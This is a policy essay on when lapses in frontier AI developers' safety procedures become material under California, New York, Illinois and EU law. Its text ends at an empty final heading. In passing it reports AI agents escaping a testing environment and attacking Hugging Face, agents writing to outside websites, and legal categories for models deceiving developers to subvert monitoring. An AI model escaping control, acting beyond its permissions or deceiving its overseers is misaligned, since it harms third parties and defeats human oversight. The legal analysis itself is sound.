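# When a lapse in an AI developer's safety procedures is serious enough for a regulator to act

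## What counts as a lapse, and what a materiality threshold decides

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Until recently they largely decided for themselves how to test their models for dangerous abilities and how to write about the results. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute, and the European Union's AI Act, with its accompanying code of practice, have since made much of that practice a legal duty. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Broadly, these laws require a large developer to assess its models for catastrophic risks, describe its method in a document that the industry calls a safety framework, follow that framework, and report serious incidents to a public authority.

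A safety-process deviation, or "lapse", is a failure to follow a procedure that a law or the developer's own framework requires for evaluating, documenting or reporting on a model's safety. For example, a team might run a test late or leave a result out of a report. Some lapses are trivial and some could come before a disaster, so regulators need a way to tell them apart. A materiality threshold is the line below which a lapse does not trigger a given legal consequence.

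### From the first test to the incident report

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, released in May 2026 to meet the Californian and European rules, describes the cycle. Before a release, staff run dangerous-capability evaluations, sets of tasks that measure whether a model could help someone do things like build a biological weapon or break into a well-defended computer network. They compare the results with capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. A model reaches one of the biology and chemistry thresholds when it can meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training make a known weapon.

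Comparing test results with a threshold takes judgement, because the tests measure proxies. OpenAI sets in advance a score that indicates a model may have reached a threshold. A lower score can help rule that out, but a higher one does not prove it, and staff then weigh other evidence, such as the findings of outside evaluators, before they decide. The company also treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that capability is itself only an indirect proxy for risk. A missed evaluation therefore tends to remove one piece of evidence from a wider judgement, and its effect on the decision can be hard to trace afterwards.

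When a model comes close to a threshold, the developer adds safeguards. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The comparison distinguishes security for the model's weights (the numerical parameters a thief would need to run a copy) from measures that keep users from misusing the model. The frameworks also set conditions under which the developer halts development or release. When the developer releases a model, it publishes a system card, which summarises what it tested and found. Afterwards the developer monitors use of the model, investigates possible safety incidents and works out whether the law requires a report.

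Lapses can occur in evaluation, documentation or reporting. A developer might test an early version of a model for hacking ability and never repeat the test on the version it releases, although its framework requires the repeat. It might run the test but leave the result out of a system card that should contain it. Or it might tell the state about an incident twenty days after discovering it, when the law allows fifteen.

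*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a watchdog's claim that OpenAI failed to publish risk assessments it had promised. OpenAI had disputed an earlier accusation under the same law, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (Fortune, 2026). *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company acknowledged not having publicly disclosed an episode in which its AI agents wrote to outside websites. Whether that was a lapse depends on whether a law or a commitment in the company's framework required disclosure at the time.

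### Lapses and incidents

An incident is something that happens in the world, such as a model escaping its developer's control or thieves taking its weights. California calls the events that a developer must report to the state "critical safety incidents". *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists the main types, which include death or injury from loss of control over a model and a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls.

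A lapse may hurt nobody. The developer that skipped the second hacking test may have released a model that could not hack anything. An incident can also happen when a developer follows every step of its framework, if the framework is too weak. For this reason, *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a compliance review, which establishes whether a company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which establishes whether the framework, as the company applies it, is good enough for the risks. An incident without a lapse suggests that the framework was inadequate. The sensible response is to change the framework rather than punish the developer for following it.

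The largest incident so far shows why regulators should separate the size of an incident from the question of whether there was a lapse. In July 2026, OpenAI models that were being tested broke out of an isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. SB 53 did not cover the attack, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack that November, he relied on consumer-protection and public-nuisance law. The size of the incident therefore cannot settle whether there was a lapse under the AI statute. Someone has to establish that separately, by comparing what the company did with what its duties were. None of this establishes that OpenAI had followed its procedures.

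A developer that fails to report a reportable incident commits a lapse, even if it did nothing wrong before the incident.

### Four decisions that can turn on the word "material"

Lawyers call a fact or a breach "material" when it is significant enough for some purpose, and arguments about materiality often go wrong because people don't state the purpose. A lapse in a safety procedure can be material for at least four purposes.

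Materiality can decide whether there is a violation at all. Anthropic (2026), a policy proposal written mainly for the US federal government, would prohibit "intentionally false or materially misleading statements" about a developer's compliance. Under that wording, a deliberate falsehood is a violation even if its subject is minor, but an honest statement that is only slightly misleading is not. The proposal would also allow penalties for failing to conduct a required evaluation, with no materiality requirement.

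A materiality threshold can also decide whether the developer has to tell anyone about a lapse. For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI's framework commits the company to update its report on a model when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks "has been materially undermined". A lapse that falls below this threshold does not trigger the update.

A regulator that knows of a violation must decide whether to act on it. The law may set the threshold for acting or leave it to the regulator's discretion. One option in Anthropic's proposal would bar the agency from seeking remedies based on its own assessment of risk and limit it to specified violations, such as missing system cards or giving an outside evaluator too little time or access.

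Finally, materiality can determine how heavy the sanction is. California's statute sets civil penalties of up to a million dollars per violation, depending on severity, and Anthropic's proposal would raise penalties for repeated violations.

The answers can differ, as an invented case shows. A large developer's framework requires a biological-weapons evaluation on the final version of every model before release. The company releases a model in California on 1 June after running the evaluation only on a version from early May. It evaluates the final version on 10 June, and the score is far below the level the company had set as a warning sign.

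This is a violation because the framework specified "before release" and, as Kodama and Chen explain, California makes a large developer's commitments in its framework legally binding. The developer probably has no critical safety incident to report, because nobody was hurt, no one stole the weights and the model deceived no one. The attorney general could reasonably send a letter asking what went wrong and take no further action. If he went to court, the nine days and the harmless score would be reasons for a small penalty.

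Now suppose that the score on 10 June is well above the warning level. The violation is the same, but for nine days the public had a model that may have needed stronger safeguards, so the case for action is much stronger and the proper penalty much larger. The lapse probably still falls outside the list of reportable incidents, so the state might learn of it only from the company's publications or from an employee who comes forward.

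Deciding that the second version is worse requires some measure of seriousness, and courts and regulators in other fields have three main ones.

Under the prejudice test, a regulator asks whether the lapse could have disadvantaged someone by changing a decision or removing a protection. The late evaluation matters under this test if a timely result could have led the company to postpone the release or strengthen the safeguards.

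Under the harm test, the regulator asks how much injury the lapse caused, or how much it raised the risk of injury. For the late evaluation, the answer depends on what the model could do between 1 and 10 June, and on who was using it.

Under the information test, the regulator asks whether the missing or false information would have mattered to a reasonable person relying on it. If the system card falsely stated on 1 June that the company had tested the final version, that might well have mattered to a government agency choosing a model, even though the later score turned out to be harmless.

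### Whether to have a threshold at all

The practical argument for a threshold is that the attorney general's staff have limited time. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law leaves penalties to civil actions by the attorney general. His office therefore has to litigate each lapse it pursues to a penalty. Bonta spoke of "80 known incidents" when he announced his suit against OpenAI. Lapses, many of which leave no visible trace, could easily outnumber incidents, and a lawyer who spends a month on a late form has less time to pursue a skipped evaluation.

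Developers can also argue that they are owed fair warning. Many commitments in the frameworks are loose enough that a company may not know when it has broken one. Homewood and colleagues cite a clause in which Anthropic said that it "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions, and it is hard to say what would breach that. With a published threshold, companies would at least know which departures carry consequences. This would only partly solve the problem, because "material" is also vague and no number is an obvious substitute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that the frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds. Replacing optional clauses with commitments of the form "if this happens, we will do that", as Homewood and colleagues suggest, would probably give companies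 clearer warning than a threshold would.

Proportionality is another reason for restraint. Most people would think it unjust to fine a company for a report that arrived an hour late. Restraint also matters because developers write the frameworks that bind them. A plausible guess is that fining a company for every minor departure from its own promises would give it a motive to promise less in the next version. The public could then end up with perfect compliance with a weaker framework.

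Small lapses, however, may be the only early evidence a regulator will get. Catastrophes are too rare to show which developers are careless, and when one does occur, the information comes too late to be useful. Bonta alleges in his suit that, before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the testing environment, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The allegation is untested, and it concerns escapes by AI agents rather than late paperwork, so it supports the argument only by analogy. Still, OpenAI has accepted part of the reasoning. In disclosure rules of September 2026, the company said that it would err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain".

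A developer that knows the threshold can also game it by splitting one long delay into several short ones or recording a skipped test as postponed. Or it can simply decide that its own lapse falls below the threshold and tell nobody. Outsiders would struggle to catch this because external checks on compliance with the frameworks are limited and, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, there are no standardised external audits.

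These objections are much stronger for some of the four decisions than for others. If the threshold governs reporting, the regulator never sees the small lapses and cannot notice that one company has had twelve of them in a year. If it governs only the sanction, the regulator loses no information, because every lapse is still on file. Homewood and colleagues describe a comparable arrangement for private reviewers. The reviewer tests a sample of the company's controls and notes any deviations, but the company holds back a release only for noncompliance in "key areas", such as the process for determining whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Even under the most demanding of the three packages they suggest, the company does not delay a release for every lapse.

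A materiality threshold works better if it is low or absent for recording and disclosing a lapse and higher for acting on it. But employees may withhold information from reviewers when they fear retaliation, Homewood and colleagues warn, and evidence that a company knew of a potential harm and did too little about it may count against the company in later litigation. A duty to record every lapse will yield honest records only if staff can record a small one without expecting serious consequences for themselves or their employer.

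## What AI laws already say about which breaches matter

Some duties in California's SB 53 cover only "material" matters, while others apply to any departure. New York and Illinois have copied most of the law's wording. The European Union's AI Act sets the main duties itself rather than holding developers to documents they wrote.

### Breaking one's own framework

SB 53 is strictest on "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the enacted text, lists four violations for which they can face civil penalties: failing to publish or submit a compliant document, making a prohibited statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to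 comply with their own framework.

The duty to comply with the framework is the broadest. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, and the duty is not limited to "material" or "substantial" failures. There is no exception for honest mistakes. The developer in the earlier example, which ran its biological-weapons evaluation nine days after release, would have broken the law even if the evaluation had been only an hour late.

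Under SB 53, the seriousness of a violation affects only the penalty, which depends on "the severity of the violation" up to a maximum of $1 million per violation (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). The law doesn't specify what makes a violation severe or how to count violations. If a developer skips the same evaluation on three models, the attorney general could argue for three violations and the developer for one, and the maximum penalty would differ by $2 million.

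SB 53 excludes some lapses by defining a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model does one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. A company that broke its own procedure for checking whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice would probably not violate the statute, however many people the advice hurt.

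Some breaches have no penalty of their own. A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and, if it redacts anything, keep the unredacted version for five years, but neither duty is in the list of penalised violations. To seek a penalty, the attorney general would have to argue that the failure also broke a promise in the framework or made a published document non-compliant. Frontier developers below the revenue line must also publish basic information and report incidents, but the penalty section applies only to large developers.

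### False statements and honest mistakes

The rule on statements is less strict. A frontier developer must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large developer must not make one about its compliance with its framework. A statement is exempt only if the developer made it in good faith and had reasonable grounds for it at the time, so a sincere statement that nobody checked could still be a violation.

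Suppose the system card of 1 June stated that the company had run the biological-weapons evaluation on the final version. That would be a false statement about compliance with the framework, and the attorney general would have to show that the falsehood was material, a term with a long history in securities law. Even if he did, the company could reply that an engineer had mislabelled the early-May version as final and that the usual checks had failed to catch the error. A court that accepted this might find no unlawful statement, but the company would still have broken its framework, because the exception covers only its statement about the evaluation, not its failure to run the evaluation on time.

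Leaving a result out of a system card can also violate a publication requirement. A large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results before or when it releases a new model. A card with no summary of a required assessment breaks this rule, and the attorney general need not show that the omission misled anyone. Cases will be harder when the card includes a summary but the summary is flattering. For example, a company could report that a model "remained below the threshold" and omit that it came close. The dispute would then be over whether the summary was materially misleading.

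### Changes to frameworks and models

SB 53 requires a developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. The statute doesn't define "material" here, and it sets no standard for the justification. A company could remove a promised evaluation from its framework on 1 June, release a model without that evaluation on 10 June and publish the new framework on 30 June. The statute's wording doesn't settle whether the old promise still bound the company on 10 June, when the old framework was the only version the public could read.

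The developer helps decide which changes to a model require a new transparency report. It must publish one when it releases a "substantially modified version" of an existing model, and its framework must describe how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough. A developer that describes a high threshold will have to publish fewer reports. A regulator asking why an updated model came out without a new report will therefore have to start with the developer's own test.

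### Which incidents a developer must report

The threshold for reporting incidents is much higher than the threshold for breaking a framework. Of SB 53's four types of critical safety incident, three require actual harm:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
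- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury.

The fourth type is a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. No one has to be injured, but the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" and must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.

If thieves copy the weights of a dangerous model and nobody has yet been hurt, the developer has no duty under this list to tell the state. The list also helps explain why, as Pho reported, SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. A loss of control that injures nobody isn't reportable, and neither is property damage far below a billion dollars. A lawyer might have argued that the deception category applied, with evidence that the models had deceived OpenAI, beyond breaking out of their environment, and that the deception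 showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The category was arguably open because a test of hacking ability is not designed to make a model deceive its developer.

California's SB 53 creates no general duty to report a lapse. When an incident qualifies, the developer must report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

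The threshold for employee reports is lower. A developer may not retaliate against a member of its safety staff for telling the attorney general about something they reasonably believe violates the statute, even if the violation is not material. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports and share them with officers and directors every quarter. In principle, then, a safety employee is protected when reporting a nine-day delay that the company itself has no duty to disclose. The chapter covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, although others can still use California's general whistleblower law.

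### Thresholds that came in by amendment

Several of these limits were late changes to the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists the changes legislators had made to address opponents' concerns. They limited certain categories of incident, presumably weight theft and loss of control, to those that result in harm, and added the exception for good-faith, reasonable statements. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

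The lower maximum penalty weakens the sanction, but the harm requirement may hamper a regulator more, because it keeps near misses out of the state's records. Removing the audits makes this worse, because an auditor might have found what the developer did not report.

SB 1047, the broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have penalised developers whose models caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for repeat offences. Since the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, the maximum penalty for a first offence would have been roughly $10 million or more. SB 53 lets the attorney general act when a developer breaks its safety procedures,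 before anyone is hurt, but the maximum penalty for each violation is much smaller.

### New York's rules on detail and timing

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original, harsher act banned releasing models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to a Future of Privacy Forum comparison written before the amendment. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

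The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains no such ban. Like California's law, it has an unqualified duty for developers to comply with their own frameworks, a rule on materially false or misleading statements, an exception for good faith, and the same four types of incident. But it differs in ways that matter for judging lapses.

New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, while California requires only a description of how the developer approaches it. New York also has a shorter deadline for incident reports, 72 hours. The 72 hours can start when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or when it learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that one has, so a company can't gain time by delaying its formal conclusion.

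The maximum fine is higher for later violations, so a company's record affects the penalty it can face. A trivial first violation might deserve almost no fine, yet it could triple the maximum for the next one. The text doesn't specify whether a court must have found the first violation before the higher maximum applies, so developers have a reason to contest even small cases.

In New York, an office within the Department of Financial Services may adopt rules to implement the act and may consider additional reporting requirements. The office could use those rules to explain what counts as a material modification or how much detail a framework needs. SB 53 gives no California agency a comparable general power. According to the Assembly analysis, legislators removed even the attorney general's proposed power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covers.

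New York can penalize breaches of one simple duty without judging their severity. Large developers must file a statement identifying their owners and contacts, and the office can charge them $1,000 for each day the statement is missing or false, after notice and a hearing. This works because a statement has either been filed or not. A flat daily charge would work less well for a missed evaluation, because a day's delay might matter a great deal for one model and hardly at all for another.

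### What an Illinois auditor has to report

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*, 2026). It is the first law in the United States to require third-party audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

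Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor must report each year on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act's section on frameworks and transparency. The auditor must also describe and explain any "material deviations" and recommend how the developer could improve its compliance. The act defines neither phrase, but since the report has to cover both, a developer could apparently comply substantially and still have material deviations.

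A private auditor will therefore often be the first outsider to decide whether a lapse matters. In the case of the late biological-weapons evaluation, the auditor could call the lapse immaterial because the delay was short and the score was low, or material because the evaluation was supposed to inform the release and came too late to do so. If the auditor calls it immaterial, the act doesn't require the report to include it. The lapse is still a violation, because Illinois, like California, penalises any failure to comply with the framework, but the attorney general may never hear of it.

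Under this arrangement, a breach must be more serious to require disclosure than to create liability, and the regulator would learn more if the thresholds were reversed. The act partly makes up for this by requiring a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, where a careful auditor could mention a run of small delays. Auditors may also report more than the minimum. It would be better still for the audit report to include an annex listing every deviation found, and to reserve the word "material" for those that need an explanation.

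The audit covers only the section on frameworks, transparency reports and statements. The duty to report critical safety incidents to the state is in another section, so an auditor who discovers that a developer missed the 72-hour deadline has no express duty to report it as a material deviation. The missed deadline might still appear in the audit report, because a framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to such incidents, and failing to report one on time may also breach that part of the framework.

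The developer must give the auditor unredacted versions of its published material, and cannot make payment depend on the results. It must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Failing to have an audit is itself a violation, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one.

### The European Union's duties and fines

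The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers regardless of what they have promised. Under Article 55, as adopted in 2024, the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and keep the model adequately secure. Systemic risk means, roughly, the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Developers can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply, and its safety and security chapter calls for them to write a framework and follow it. The code is voluntary, so departing from it doesn't automatically infringe the act, but a developer that does so needs another way to show that it met its duties.

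This changes what a regulator asks about the late evaluation. In California, the attorney general compares the evaluation with the company's promise. The European Commission, which enforces these duties, would ask whether relying on an early-May test to release the model was an inadequate evaluation under Article 55. The company might argue that the two versions were almost identical, so the early test was good enough. If it was right, the broken promise would be evidence of poor discipline but not necessarily an infringement.

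The definition of a serious incident also differs. Article 3(49) of the act as adopted covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment, with no billion-dollar minimum. The code's safety chapter, published in July 2025, gives signatories two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Cybersecurity breaches include the theft of a model's weights, so a signatory would have to report a theft to European regulators even if nobody had been hurt, which California does not require.

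Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a general-purpose AI provider that intentionally or negligently infringes the act up to 3% of its global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the Commission's *Article 101*. The nature, gravity and duration of the infringement affect the amount. Fines must also be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase them, according to SpringLex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, an unofficial copy of the text. Article 99, which covers penalties for most other companies under the act, lists more factors, including the number of people affected and what the company did to limit the harm. Regulators elsewhere could use these factors to help define "severity".

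*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the European Commission wide discretion over which cases to open. The Commission "may initiate proceedings" over conduct that could lead to a fine, and that provision sets no minimum severity. It can order interim measures before opening proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, but only if there is a preliminary finding of infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the act protects. It can also reopen a closed case if its earlier decision rested on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, or if the systemic risks from the model have changed significantly. A lapse that looked harmless when the Commission closed the case may therefore matter later, after users discover what the model can do.

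These powers are new. The procedural rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* gives August 2026 as the start of full enforcement for new models and August 2027 for models on the market before August 2025.

The table sets the main thresholds side by side.

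| Law | Duty | Materiality word | Penalty factor | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Comply with own framework | None | Severity; up to $1 million per violation | Attorney general sues; court rules |
| California SB 53 | Make no false statements about catastrophic risk or compliance | "Materially" false or misleading; exception if in good faith and reasonable | Same | Same |
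| California SB 53 | Publish a changed framework within 30 days | "Material modification" | Same | Developer judges first; attorney general can sue |
| California SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents | Actual harm, or deception showing "materially increased" risk | Same | Developer judges first; attorney general can sue |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar duties; framework "in detail" | Same as California | Severity; up to $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney general sues; state office may make rules |
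| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties, plus a yearly audit | For the audit: "substantially complied", "material deviations" | Severity; up to $1 million, then $3 million | Auditor reports; attorney general sues |
| EU AI Act | Evaluate and mitigate systemic risk; report incidents | "Serious" incident | Intent or negligence required; gravity and duration; up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Commission fines; Court of Justice reviews |

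### Why a vague promise is safer for the developer

Under the state laws, a developer has some control over how many ways it can break the law. Suppose one company promises to run its biological-weapons evaluation on the final version of a model, in the week before release, with two outside evaluators, while another promises to "assess biological risk as appropriate before release". Both then test only an early version, three weeks before release, with one outside evaluator. The first company has broken three promises and could face up to $3 million in penalties in California if a court counts each separately. The second has probably broken none, although the public is exposed to the same risk.

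The rule on statements adds to this advantage, because "we tested the final version on 28 May" is easier to disprove than "we conducted appropriate testing". An Illinois audit could add to it further, since an auditor who checks compliance with a vague framework will find few deviations, and the company can then publish a clean report. Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance from adequacy, and the audit mainly reviews compliance. The recommendations it calls for concern how to ensure compliance with the act, so an auditor has no clear mandate to tell a company that its promises are too weak.

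A developer that already has a precise framework can also make it vaguer. It would have to publish the change and a justification, which critics could attack, but the state statutes don't let the attorney general reject the change merely because the new promise is weaker.

It is unclear how strongly companies respond to this incentive, because the argument rests on the wording of the laws and not on evidence about how frameworks have changed. The fines are probably too small to matter much. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.01% of that revenue. A public lawsuit accusing a company of breaking its safety promises could harm it far more by damaging its reputation, and lawyers who want to avoid one will prefer "may" to "will". But engineers need precise instructions, and some customers will want precise assurances. A company could satisfy both sides with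 detailed internal procedures and a loose public framework, which would leave outsiders worse off.

### Minimum content and outside standards

SB 53 sets the topics a developer's framework must address but largely leaves the developer to decide how much to promise on each. There are ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, cybersecurity and the risks of using models inside the company. A framework that left one out wouldn't comply. But according to the Assembly analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures, and requires developers only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. A company could address capability thresholds by writing that it sets them case by case, which would commit it to very little.

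New York's requirement of detail is a better answer. If a framework is too vague to describe "in detail" how the company handles a topic, the attorney general can argue that the framework itself breaks the law. But a vague document may count as only one violation, while a precise one creates many chances to commit a violation. New York's office could narrow this difference with a rule listing what each part of a framework must specify, such as which version of a model the company will test and how long before release.

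Another reply is to have someone other than the developer set the standard. Article 55 of the AI Act does this by requiring a European provider to evaluate its model properly even if the provider promised nothing in its framework. A separate Illinois bill would treat a developer as compliant with part of the bill if it had a suitable safety protocol and agreed to be bound by the safety requirements of the EU's code. SB 53 applies the same idea more narrowly, to incident reports. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal reporting rule that is equivalent to the state's or stricter, and a developer that chooses to follow the federal rule violates California law if it then fails to do so.

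Outside standards are fairly easy to write for incident reporting, because deadlines and lists of facts don't depend much on the technology. Dangerous-capability evaluations change with the technology, so a rule that named particular tests might require companies to run obsolete ones within a year or two. A general standard such as "state of the art" avoids this problem but brings back much of the uncertainty that precise promises would have removed.

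Without any new law, prosecutors could also weaken the incentive to make vague promises. Because the state statutes don't define severity, an attorney general could announce that a small departure from an unusually demanding promise will normally attract a low penalty or none. That would lower the legal risk of making precise promises without raising the risk of making vague ones, since a company that promised almost nothing may have committed no violation for a court to penalise.

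## Establishing what was required and what was done

A reviewer has to establish that a lapse happened before anyone can decide whether it matters. The reviewer, who might work for a regulator, an auditor or a court, first finds the version of the framework that applied at the time, because using the wrong version would mean checking the wrong promise. They then turn the relevant promise into something they can check, examine the records, and write down any deviation along with any doubt about it.

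### Finding the version in force

Frameworks change often. Anthropic's running list of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026) shows eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026) followed on 8 July. Five of these nine versions took effect in less than five months.

The reviewer should establish the date of the conduct and then get the version of the safety procedures that applied on that date, preferably from the company's own document system. The public copy may be out of date, since California gives a developer 30 days to publish a material change. A log of what changed and why also helps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies' commitments had weakened over time, and that without a log outsiders can't easily tell a sensible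 adaptation from a retreat.

A company may also have more than one safety policy. Gallagher describes one case in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks companies' safety policies. She reports that just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate, much thinner "Frontier Compliance Framework" to satisfy the law and kept its more detailed policy as a voluntary one. If that is right, breaking a promise in the detailed policy would not in itself violate Anthropic's duty to follow its framework, though a false public statement about that policy might still violate the rule on misleading statements.

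OpenAI's documents raise a similar problem. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) records the release of a new version on 15 April 2025, and the company added its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. A reviewer might therefore need different documents for a lapse in February 2026 and one in July. In August, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. But on 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 announcement when it mentioned the framework, so the 2025 version was probably still in force.

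### Turning a promise into something checkable

Homewood and colleagues describe three ways to assess whether a company has kept a promise. The simplest is to grade the promise as the company wrote it, for example by giving "solicit internal and external feedback on the capabilities report" a pass or a fail. This takes few resources and is easy to explain, but two reviewers could interpret the wording differently and give different grades.

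Another way is to break the promise into controls. The company, or a firm it hires, writes down an objective, which is what must be true if the company is keeping its promise. It then lists policies, processes or technical measures that support the objective, each of which a reviewer can mark "yes" or "no". In Homewood and colleagues' example, the objective is that a model's safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that its risks are acceptable) stays accurate after release. The controls are:

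- two team members are responsible for monitoring the safety case;
- engineers on call have a procedure for escalating incidents;
- product managers have a system for sorting user feedback;
- staff review the threat model every quarter;
- staff meet to discuss the safety case after each release.

The remaining method grades the maturity of a process on a five-level scale. A company that promised to forecast when its models will reach capability thresholds would be at the lowest level if it made few or no forecasts, and at the third level, the usual target, if it made them consistently and used them in its decisions. This is a good way to help a company improve, but it is less useful to a court, which has to decide whether the company was keeping its promise on a particular day.

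For a regulator, controls are usually the best of the three. In the earlier example of the late biological-weapons evaluation, a reviewer could check whether the tested and released versions have the same identifier, whether the evaluation finished before the release, and whether the person who approved the release had seen the score. The last check goes beyond what the company promised, so failing it would be worth recording but would not be a violation.

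The same caution applies to any list of controls. The law binds the developer to its framework, but someone else may have written the controls later. If only one person is monitoring the safety case, the company has missed a control, but it has broken its promise only if the safety case became inaccurate. A company could also pass all five checks and still have an inaccurate safety case.

Many promises are too vague to turn into controls. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria based largely on risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. They measure what the companies wrote, not how often they followed it, so a company that scored 8% might have kept all of its few promises.

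The reasons for the low scores are more useful to a reviewer than the scores. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for decisions as serious as pausing development, and they often didn't make clear who had the final say. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Several companies have since rewritten their frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring involves judgement. Still, they calculate that a company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would score 54%, so much of the vagueness is avoidable.

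A reviewer can deal with loose language by sorting a framework's sentences before checking compliance. A company can breach a sentence that demands or forbids something, but not one that only encourages it. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) examined which actions OpenAI's framework allows, refuses, demands, encourages or discourages, and reached the conclusion in their title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*.

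A developer can also state a goal clearly without committing to meet it. Anthropic's policy now comes with a public list of goals, which the company describes as "ambitious but achievable". According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic accepts that missing one would "reflect poorly" on it. One of the goals was to write an internal report on its data retention policies, and anyone with access could check whether that report exists. But Anthropic would not have broken a rule by missing this goal.

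### Checking the records

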